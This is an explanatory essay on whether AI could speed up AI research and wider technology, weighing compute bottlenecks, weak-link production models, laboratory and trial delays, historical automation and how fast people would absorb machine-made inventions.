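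In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

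On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". According to a document from a day earlier about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the prospectus is about where research is heading.

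Acting on expectations is reasonable because a benchmark shows faster progress only after companies have done the research behind it, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But in the filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it means, how much faster it expects research to become, or when. The filing is therefore evidence of what the company believes, and adds little to METR's evidence of what has already happened.

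Other forecasts range widely. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. AI experts gave this a 20 per cent chance and experienced general forecasters 8 per cent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

### Can clever researchers make up for a lack of chips?

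Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, it would still have to test its ideas by training models, which takes computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They look at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024.

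Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and companies moved strongly towards it, as expected if each can easily replace the other. For every 1 per cent that wages rose relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, high enough for cheap AI labour to make up for a fixed supply of chips.

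But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so Whitfill and Wu also counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more thinking produces no more progress unless there are also more experiments.

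The two results have opposite implications. If the elasticity is below one and the number of chips is fixed, AI research can explode only if algorithms get easier to improve as they get better. But if they did, a fixed team of human researchers could eventually cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. Yet Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If the assumed ratio is wrong by a constant factor, it would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong. The first result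 is fragile too, since calculating the price of computing differently lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just below one.

Companies can also learn from smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. That would raise the limit on progress but not remove it. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

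### Do better algorithms need more computing power?

Chips may limit algorithmic progress in another way. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed known improvements from small models, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more computing the models needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of less than ten.

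Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes with two designs, the Transformer, which underlies modern language models, and an older one called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If this trend held up to the amounts of computation that companies used in 2023, the Transformer's advantage would be several hundredfold. In total, the researchers can explain an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help large models more than small ones.

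If the paper is right, much of the apparent improvement in algorithms came partly from using more chips, so a company with a fixed number of chips would also make slower progress on algorithms. The paper's figures imply that efficiency improved by a factor of 2.1 a year instead of three. In the three-term test, this lowers r to about 0.7 and raises the threshold for the second term to 0.23. Limited computing would also make such improvements harder to discover, because a method that works very well in large models may look ordinary in small ones.

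This evidence also has weaknesses. Ho and colleagues had looked for improvements that grow with scale and judged their effect negligible. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Their study also leaves out progress since 2023, including most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the history may be a poor guide to what AI researchers could find. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they had ever larger computers and little reason to look for anything else. AI researchers limited to a fixed number of chips might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

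Companies are still adding chips quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. But the supply of computing power could tighten. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

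AI could speed up AI research without doing much for the rest of technology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow capabilities to speed up its own development. For example, a system that excels at making training code run faster can help build a better version of itself, even if it is no better at designing turbines or running hospitals.

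AI is suited to improving algorithms, as it is to much of mathematics, because a computer can check the results. For a training algorithm, it can measure whether the model trains faster. It is harder to check whether a model has better judgement or learns well in an unfamiliar setting, and better algorithms may not supply the data a model needs to improve at either.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency at first raises broad capability by 0.5 per cent, but later by only 0.1 per cent. Even if efficiency growth speeds up from 10 to 40 per cent a year over the same period, growth in broad capability falls from 5 to 4 per cent a year. AI research would then be accelerating while its benefits to everyone else arrived more slowly.

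AI could also speed up only certain parts of AI research. If AI could improve only one of two necessary training steps that each use half the computing power, training would become at most twice as efficient. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in growth spurts, each ending when the parts that AI can't improve begin to dominate.

METR's estimate mostly concerns well-specified tasks with clear answers, so it is stronger evidence of narrow acceleration than of broad acceleration. Narrow progress could still lead to broader progress. An AI system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly make them useful in fields with little data. Companies can also use revenue from narrow products, such as coding assistants, to buy the chips and data that broader abilities require.

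## What could slow progress if ideas became plentiful?

A computer can check a proof or time a training run, but most new technology has to work in the physical world. Somebody has to make the drug, cast the alloy or plant the seed, and then wait for the results. If AI made good ideas plentiful, these slower steps would determine how fast technology advanced. How much they slowed it would depend on how far extra ideas could make up for scarce experiments and how soon machines took over the experiments too.

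### How a weak link limits output

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, represent weak links with a production function in which tasks are complements, so more work on one task is worth little without more of the others. Its simplest form is

Y = (Y1^θ + Y2^θ + … + Yn^θ)^(1/θ), with θ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, Y1 to Yn are the amounts of each task, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, θ (theta) is negative.

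When the elasticity is one half, θ is −1 and the equation becomes 1/Y = 1/Y1 + 1/Y2 + … + 1/Yn. This is why no amount of analysis could more than double the discoveries of a laboratory that also depends on experiments. With 2 units each of analysis and experiments, 1/Y is 1/2 + 1/2, so output is 1. With unlimited analysis, the analysis term falls to 0, so 1/Y is 1/2 and output is 2.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. In a competitive market, each task's share of total costs equals its share of the sum in the brackets. Suppose that a group of tasks accounts for a share s of costs and then becomes unlimited. Because θ is negative, the terms for those tasks shrink to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Raising that to the power 1/θ gives the gain in output:

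(1 − s)^(1/θ) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If software accounts for 2 per cent of GDP and σ is 0.5, free and unlimited software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent. The gain depends heavily on both s and σ:

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

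The formula keeps the inputs to all other tasks fixed. If the programmers and computers that used to produce software moved to other work, they would add roughly another 2 per cent. A bigger reservation is that AI, besides making software cheap, takes over tasks that people do now, which raises s itself.

Charles Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI with human-level creativity could make those decisions too, which would remove that weak link but leave the physical ones. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while making its dangers arrive sooner. Someone misusing an AI with superhuman programming skills could do great harm by breaking a single link, such as the financial system.

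### Bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same production function to research. In this model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. A laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between machines and people in whatever way produces the fastest progress. When θ is −1, its speed compared with all-human research is

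1 / (f/√C + 1 − f)²

Here f is the share of tasks that are automated, and C is how many times more work a dollar buys from machines than from people at those tasks. If C is unlimited, f/√C vanishes and the speed of progress is multiplied by 1/(1 − f)². With half the tasks automated, progress is four times as fast. One doubling comes from the automated tasks no longer delaying the others, and the second comes from spending the money saved on twice as many people for the remaining tasks. With 90 per cent automated, each effect is tenfold, so progress is a hundred times as fast.

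| Tasks that machines do | Machines 10 times as cost-effective | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 6.8 times | 28 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 9.6 times | 84 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |

Making machines more than ten times as cost-effective gains little when they do only half the tasks, but their cost matters most once they do nearly all of them.

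Laboratories already use computers, microscopes and centrifuges, so all-human research is only a convenient baseline. In the United States, about a third of R&D spending goes on things other than labour. On that basis, Jones calculates that progress would be 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, progress would be 44 per cent faster. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers still do, however intelligent it was.

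These multiples describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. Diminishing returns to research would then erode it unless research effort kept growing.

The evidence that θ is near −1 comes mostly from human teams. Jones cites earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But those estimates rely on small differences between the people on a project, so they are weak evidence about a team with a million tireless members. A cruder check supports the same conclusion. Computers already do calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy has not improved by anything like that factor.

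### Plentiful ideas and scarce experiments

If AI supplied ideas but people still did everything else, f would be small. If thinking up hypotheses made up 5 per cent of the tasks in a field, unlimited skill at it would speed up progress by only 11 per cent (1/0.95²). Blekhman similarly calculates in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent.

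*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which AI does the routine work and people supply the insight. If 90 per cent of scientific work is routine and 10 per cent is a series of insights that each depend on the last, science can go at most about ten times as fast. This limit is well below the hundredfold gain in Benjamin Jones's model, because money saved on automated tasks can't shorten that series. More laboratories can run separate experiments at the same time, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it.

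AI with human-level creativity could supply the insight that research needs, but it would still have to wait for each result. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that adding computing power for artificial researchers could outweigh the rising difficulty of research, but it limits this argument to the thinking involved, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

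Scientists may already be producing hypotheses faster than they can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In a 40-hour week, that would allow about 21 per cent more work. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half also said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI helps scientists less in the laboratory than elsewhere. These are scientists' own impressions, and progress could be speeding up overall even as the backlog grows, but a growing backlog is what one would expect if testing were the slowest step.

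Better ideas could also reduce the number of experiments needed for each discovery. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year and five are right. If AI chose better hypotheses and 20 were right, discoveries would quadruple with no extra equipment. Even perfect choices would yield only 100 correct hypotheses a year, though some might be much more valuable than others. It is also unclear how well anyone can choose in advance. In the trial by Si and colleagues, expert scores for research proposals were a poor guide to how the finished projects turned out.

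Laboratories could also test more. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes fields in which software can order a physical experiment as a service and receive the result without a person in between. According to the paper, fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they remove testing bottlenecks. In the meantime, people with practical laboratory experience could discard unpromising proposals before scarce equipment was used on them. Once ideas are abundant, the number of discoveries grows about as fast as the capacity to test ideas. A field that expanded its laboratory capacity by 20 per cent a year would then progress much faster than most fields do now, though much more slowly than the supply of ideas grew.

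### A drug in trials

Benjamin Jones lists steps in developing a cancer drug, such as finding the mutation that drives the cancer, working out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, and finding a compound that blocks that protein with few side effects. Researchers then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI can already help with the early steps, but a trial that measures patients' health after a year takes at least a year.

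Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, has reached the last of these stages, Phase 3, the large trial that normally comes before a company applies for approval. The first patient in the trial received the drug on 9 September 2026. The company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Patients would face that wait however quickly AI had designed the drug.

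Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, with three spent on discovery and design and seven on trials. If discovery and design were instant, it would reach patients in seven years, about 1.4 times as fast. Halving the length of the trials as well would cut the total to three and a half years.

Trials of different drugs can run at the same time, so the length of each trial doesn't limit how many new drugs arrive each year. The supply of patients, hospitals and money does. If AI proposed ten times as many promising compounds but the world could run only twice as many trials, about twice as many drugs would result, or more if AI also chose compounds that were more likely to work.

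A fixed wait, such as the time a drug trial takes, slows progress most when each discovery has to build on the result of the last. If researchers need to know how one drug behaves in people before they can design its successor, each generation of drugs takes years. The wait has little effect on the long-run growth rate if the next project can start without that knowledge, because it then postpones the benefits only once.

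### How the gains differ between fields

The most detailed estimates for individual fields come from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). Its lead authors are Johannes Hermle, Lukas Althoff and Benjamin Jones, who built the model described above. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the study classified 207,049 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026, using a catalogue of 7,262 scientific tasks. The study combined these sessions with a survey of 528 researchers and a language model's ratings of how well AI could do each task.

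Collecting data takes about 29 per cent of research time but accounts for only about 12 per cent of scientists' Claude sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI was rated least able to do, which includes most physical work.

The study then estimates how much more research each field could produce on the same budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives these results:

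| Field | If scientists fully used current AI | If AI did all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Biology and materials science would also gain three- to fourfold in the second scenario. Researchers in these laboratory fields spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work.

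The estimates for current AI are close to what scientists would gain by spending their saved hours on more research. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, says current AI could take over between 27 and 52 per cent of the hours researchers spend on a new project. Savings of that size would allow 1.37 to 2.08 times as much research in the same time.

Benjamin Jones's formula with θ at −1 also comes close to the larger estimates if AI is about 16 times as cost-effective as people. A field with no physical work then speeds up 16-fold, and one in which people still do 40 per cent of the tasks speeds up 3.3-fold. The Anthropic model is more detailed, but the comparison suggests that the gain in computer science is limited by the cost of AI and would keep rising as AI became cheaper. In chemistry, the physical work limits the gain, so even free AI would raise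 it only to about sixfold (1/0.4²). Robots that cut the physical share from 40 to 10 per cent would raise the gain from 3.3-fold to 9.5-fold with no change in the cost of AI.

All these figures are scenarios, not measurements of what has happened. They leave out much of the cost of equipment and materials, which could further lower the gains in laboratory fields, and they do not measure the quality of the hypotheses. The classifier that assigned sessions to tasks was wrong about three times in ten when the researchers tested it on artificial transcripts, although results for broad groups of tasks changed little when they kept only the sessions classified with high confidence.

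Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will be able to carry out entire research projects independently. Radar Digital reports that about 40 per cent of surveyed researchers expect this by 2030, while 16 per cent think it will never happen. Most of those surveyed work in the life and health sciences and already use AI.

### What seventy years of automation suggest

Research is only part of the economy, and factories, building sites and hospitals also have to adopt new technology. Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to estimate how much weak links matter across the economy. In their model, firms do each task with machines or with people, whichever costs less. Machines and people can both get better at a task over time, and other improvements can raise productivity everywhere.

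A firm switches to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. At that pace, 24 years after the switch, the machine does the task for about half of what a worker would cost.

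They calculate that total factor productivity would have grown 87 per cent less between 1950 and 2023 if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while people and machines kept improving at their actual rates. The tasks that people still did would have limited the gains from better machines. If the same proportion applied to the 1.3 per cent a year in Charles Jones's rough accounts, less than 0.2 per cent would remain. AI that only improved on what computers already do would probably have a similarly small effect.

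The 87 per cent figure depends on estimates of which tasks firms automated in each year. No official statistics record this, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that firms automate tasks for which labour is unusually expensive.

They then simulate the future with a model in which automation speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American business as a whole, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy automate like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes and incomes reach infinity around 2060. Even in that scenario, growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

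These figures come from the draft of 29 March 2026 and, according to that draft, may change. They have already changed a good deal. According to an earlier draft, quoted in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), a growth explosion might become detectable only some time after 2100.

### Could automation outrun the weak links?

Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but think machines will remove them much faster than in the past. The blog Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30 per cent. By the blog's account, machines take over about 2 per cent of tasks each year in their main scenario, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. If machines took over 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, people would still be doing 36 per cent of the tasks they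 started with after 50 years.

The production function shows how much the pace matters. Suppose machines are so plentiful that only human tasks limit output, the number of workers is fixed, and they are equally productive at every remaining task. As in the example from Aghion and colleagues, output then grows because the same people work on fewer and fewer tasks. The growth rates are:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth with σ = 0.2 | Growth with σ = 0.5 |
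|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 4% |
| 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 30% | 56% | 104% |

Growth stays modest with either elasticity if automation continues at its historical pace, but at 10 or 30 per cent a year, automation pushes growth far beyond anything in economic history, even with strong bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor attributes the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model mainly to its low elasticity, but the table suggests that the rate of automation matters at least as much. The highest rates would also require machines to multiply quickly enough to stay plentiful.

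Automation could speed up this much if AI were general enough to learn a whole occupation at once. Jones gives examples of work he expects to stay human for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI, using general-purpose robots, to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, especially in software. This is good evidence about office work, but applying it to physical work is a guess, because robots also need hands, motors and batteries that somebody has to manufacture.

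Machines can also replace a whole process instead of doing each of its steps. AlphaFold, for instance, can often predict a protein's structure without the long series of laboratory procedures that scientists used to need. Jones and Tonetti allow for this in principle, since they treat a new method as a cheaper way of doing an old task, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox and plough. But they estimate how often such replacements happen from decades when machines could seldom redesign a process themselves.

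Coey also points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. If testing drugs became the main obstacle to selling them, for example, faster testing would become very valuable. The model has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Coey doesn't calculate how much including any of these would change the results, and concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

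Davidson and colleagues model a separate AI feedback loop and prove that it can accelerate despite weak links if automation advances fast enough. For example, suppose AI and people start with equal labour and half the tasks each, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If AI labour grows a hundredfold while people keep the same tasks, the feedback almost disappears. But if AI's share of the tasks rises to 91 per cent over the same period, another 1 per cent of AI labour still adds 0.5 per cent to research, as it did at the start.

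In this example, the feedback stays at full strength only if the share of tasks left to people falls by a factor of roughly the square root of the growth in AI labour. If AI labour grew tenfold a year, AI would have to take over about two-thirds of people's remaining tasks every year. It might manage that for a while in software or mathematics, but it would be much harder in fields that need hospitals or factories, and faster growth in AI labour would only raise the required pace. If automation fell behind that pace, the feedback would weaken but growth would continue, at a rate that depended on how quickly machines took over the remaining tasks.

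Some weak links would remain even if machines did all the work. Bayesian Investor expects the main limits after 2030 to be things like energy supply rather than human labour. Automation also does not shorten natural processes. A robot can plant wheat and measure the harvest, but it still has to wait for the wheat to grow.

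## Would machines keep a technological lead, or would people share it?

People would probably share most of what machines invented, but only after a delay, and the faster machines advanced, the further behind that delay would leave people. Because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, a foundry staffed by people can use an alloy designed by an AI system. But the foundry's managers first have to hear about the alloy, decide whether it is worth adopting, buy new furnaces and retrain the staff. By the time they finish, machines may have designed a better alloy.

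### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, distinguish between T, the level technology would reach if new techniques spread instantly, and A, the level in actual use. Here, T can stand for the frontier that machines have reached and A for the technology used in industry run by people. A rises in proportion to the gap between them:

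dA/dt = φ(T − A)

The number φ (phi) is the speed of absorption. If φ is 0.1 and the frontier is not advancing, human industry closes the gap at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

Now suppose T grows at a constant rate g. If A grows more slowly than T, the gap widens relative to A, which speeds A up. If A grows faster, the gap narrows and A slows down. A therefore ends up growing at g as well, so dA/dt equals gA, and

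gA = φ(T − A), which gives A/T = φ/(φ + g)

If φ is 0.1 and the frontier grows at 2 per cent a year, human industry settles at 83 per cent of the frontier (0.1/0.12). If the frontier grows at 30 per cent a year, human industry settles at 25 per cent (0.1/0.4).

Human industry would still gain a great deal in the second case. If machines suddenly raised the frontier's growth from 2 to 30 per cent a year, growth in the technology that people use would climb from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent after five years and 28 per cent after ten. Over the decade, that technology would improve about sixfold, compared with 1.2-fold at the old pace, while the frontier would improve 20-fold. Human industry would end up using technology that machines had 4.6 years earlier, compared with a lag of nine years before the acceleration.

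The long-run ratio depends only on how g compares with φ. Human industry would need a φ of 1.5, absorbing technology 15 times as fast, to stay at 83 per cent of a frontier growing at 30 per cent a year. Nelson and Phelps thought that education raises φ. Their evidence came from American farming, where better-educated farmers adopted productive innovations earlier because they could judge what they read in farm journals. Less-educated farmers sensibly waited until a neighbour had succeeded. AI could similarly raise φ by helping small manufacturers find suitable inventions and adapt them to their equipment.

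Nelson and Phelps also give a simpler model, in which every technique comes into use after a fixed lag. With a lag of ten years, human industry would be at 82 per cent of the frontier if the frontier grew at 2 per cent a year, but at only 5 per cent if it grew at 30 per cent a year. They find this model less realistic, because firms have more reason to hurry when the unused techniques are more profitable. But some delays, such as the years it takes to train a surgeon, hardly respond to profit.

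### When a follower falls behind for good

In Nelson and Phelps's model, a wider gap always helps the follower grow, because there is more to copy. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, consider a version in which distant technology is also harder to adopt. If the follower invents nothing itself, its growth rate in the two versions is:

- Nelson and Phelps: φ(T/A − 1)
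- Benhabib and Spiegel: φ(1 − A/T)

As A falls further behind T, the first expression rises without limit, but the second never exceeds φ. With φ at 0.1, a follower can gain at most 10 per cent a year by copying. If the frontier grows faster than that, the follower never catches up, and the ratio of A to T shrinks towards zero.

| Growth of the frontier | Long-run A/T, Nelson and Phelps | Long-run A/T, Benhabib and Spiegel |
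|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 80% |
| 5% | 67% | 50% |
| 8% | 56% | 20% |
| 30% | 25% | falls towards zero |

A follower can keep up with a faster-growing frontier if it also makes its own inventions. If human researchers alone kept technology growing at 1.4 per cent a year, human industry could keep up with a frontier growing at just under 11.4 per cent.

Human technology could keep improving even as it fell permanently behind. If the frontier's growth jumped to 30 per cent, human industry in this version would drop from 80 per cent of the frontier to 8 per cent in ten years, but its own technology would double. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) presents a harsher model of developing economies, in which a follower can get stuck at a minimal level of technology that doesn't depend on the frontier.

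Benhabib and Spiegel compared the two versions using productivity in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, with the United States as the leader. The version in which followers can keep falling behind fitted the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to match American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995, the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans were better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

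These results are reassuring about ordinary growth, but they provide little evidence about a frontier that advances at 30 per cent a year. In the model, the threshold rises when the leader advances faster, so countries that easily kept up with the United States might not keep up with machines.

Whether people shared the lead would depend largely on the form that inventions took. People can use a drug, a seed or a computer program without knowing how it was designed, so a wide technological gap needn't make such products harder to use. But a manufacturing process may require sensors and materials that come from several earlier inventions. A firm that had skipped those inventions would have to adopt them first, and it would have more to adopt with each year of delay. Human industry would be least likely to fall behind if machines sold finished products, or if AI also helped people install everything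 a new process needed.

### How long past technologies took to spread

The longest record of absorption comes from comparisons between countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimate how long 31 technologies took to reach up to 139 countries after their invention. The average is 41 years, close to the 45 years that Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found for 15 technologies. Fink and colleagues also estimate how intensively developing economies use each technology compared with advanced economies, once it has arrived:

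| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Intensity of use in developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Lags have become much shorter, especially for digital technologies, but the newest figures probably understate them. The 4G data end in 2023, 14 years after the first network opened, so they can't yet include a country that will take 20 years. They also count everyone within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Solar power and electric cars had lags of 56 and 37 years, which suggests that physical technology can still spread slowly, although both were expensive for decades after their invention.

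How much people use a technology can matter more than when it arrives. *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018), a blog post, quotes research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on the growing income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. They found that differences in how countries adopted technology account for about 75 per cent of the divergence, and that the intensity of use was critical. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* reports that income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Ideas from the Industrial Revolution were non-rival, like any others, but a gap still persisted for two centuries.

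*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, offers a rough guide to φ. It finds that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4 per cent a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. If φ were 0.04 in Nelson and Phelps's model, human industry would settle at 67 per cent of a frontier growing at 2 per cent a year, and at 12 per cent of one growing at 30 per cent. The 4 per cent figure is only weak evidence that a φ of 0.1 may be optimistic by historical standards, because it measures the spread of single technologies rather than progress in technology as a whole.

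However, poor countries often lacked the electricity, roads and finance that new technology required. A human-run factory in the same town as a machine-run one would share its power supply and many of its suppliers, so it should be able to catch up much faster than Mali did with Britain.

### Using a result and understanding it

Mathematicians quickly absorbed the best-known AI results of 2026. Outside experts soon simplified the unit distance proof, and other researchers found their own proofs of OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices within two months. But these were famous problems that attracted some of the best mathematicians. Lesser-known results may go unstudied for much longer, particularly if AI systems produce thousands of them.

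This worry is central to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the declaration appeared three days after OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of a new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed it, simplified it and connected it with earlier work, until it was ready for a textbook. The medallists warn that producing answers ever faster could damage this process, which takes time and depends on people.

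In terms of the catch-up model, the declaration implies that AI could raise g and lower φ at once. Mathematicians often give students problems to help them develop research skills. If machines solve those problems first and fewer people learn the skills, fewer people will be able to explain what the machines discover next.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested, so computer-checked machine proofs are just more tools for them. Similarly, hardly anyone who navigates by satellite understands how the system works. In the other response, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems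 and stay poor at explaining them. If it learned to explain well, it could raise φ too. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry their field's basic insights in their heads, but still expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits.

Nguyen's argument is stronger for productivity, because a factory gains from a better catalyst even if its chemists don't know why it works. The medallists' concern matters more for invention, because people will find it hard to improve on results they don't understand. Human industry could therefore keep up by using new technology while human researchers contributed less and less to the frontier.

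### Secrecy and ownership

Even a non-rival idea can have an owner, who may keep it secret or patent it. Some such protection is necessary in a market economy. Benhabib and Spiegel ask why any firm would pay for research if its rivals could copy the results immediately and for free. In the models they review, copying is expensive or takes time, so the inventor stays ahead long enough to profit. An economy in which companies run AI inventors for profit would therefore have technological leads by design.

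The companies that own the machines would hold those leads, but other companies might rent the same machines. A carmaker with a human workforce could rent AI to do its research and use the resulting designs, instead of waiting for a machine-run competitor's ideas to spread. If the AI's owner charged a high price, the carmaker would still get the technology but lose much of the profit to the owner. Companies with human workforces would fall behind technologically only if the AI's owners refused to sell access or if the companies were slow to use the designs.

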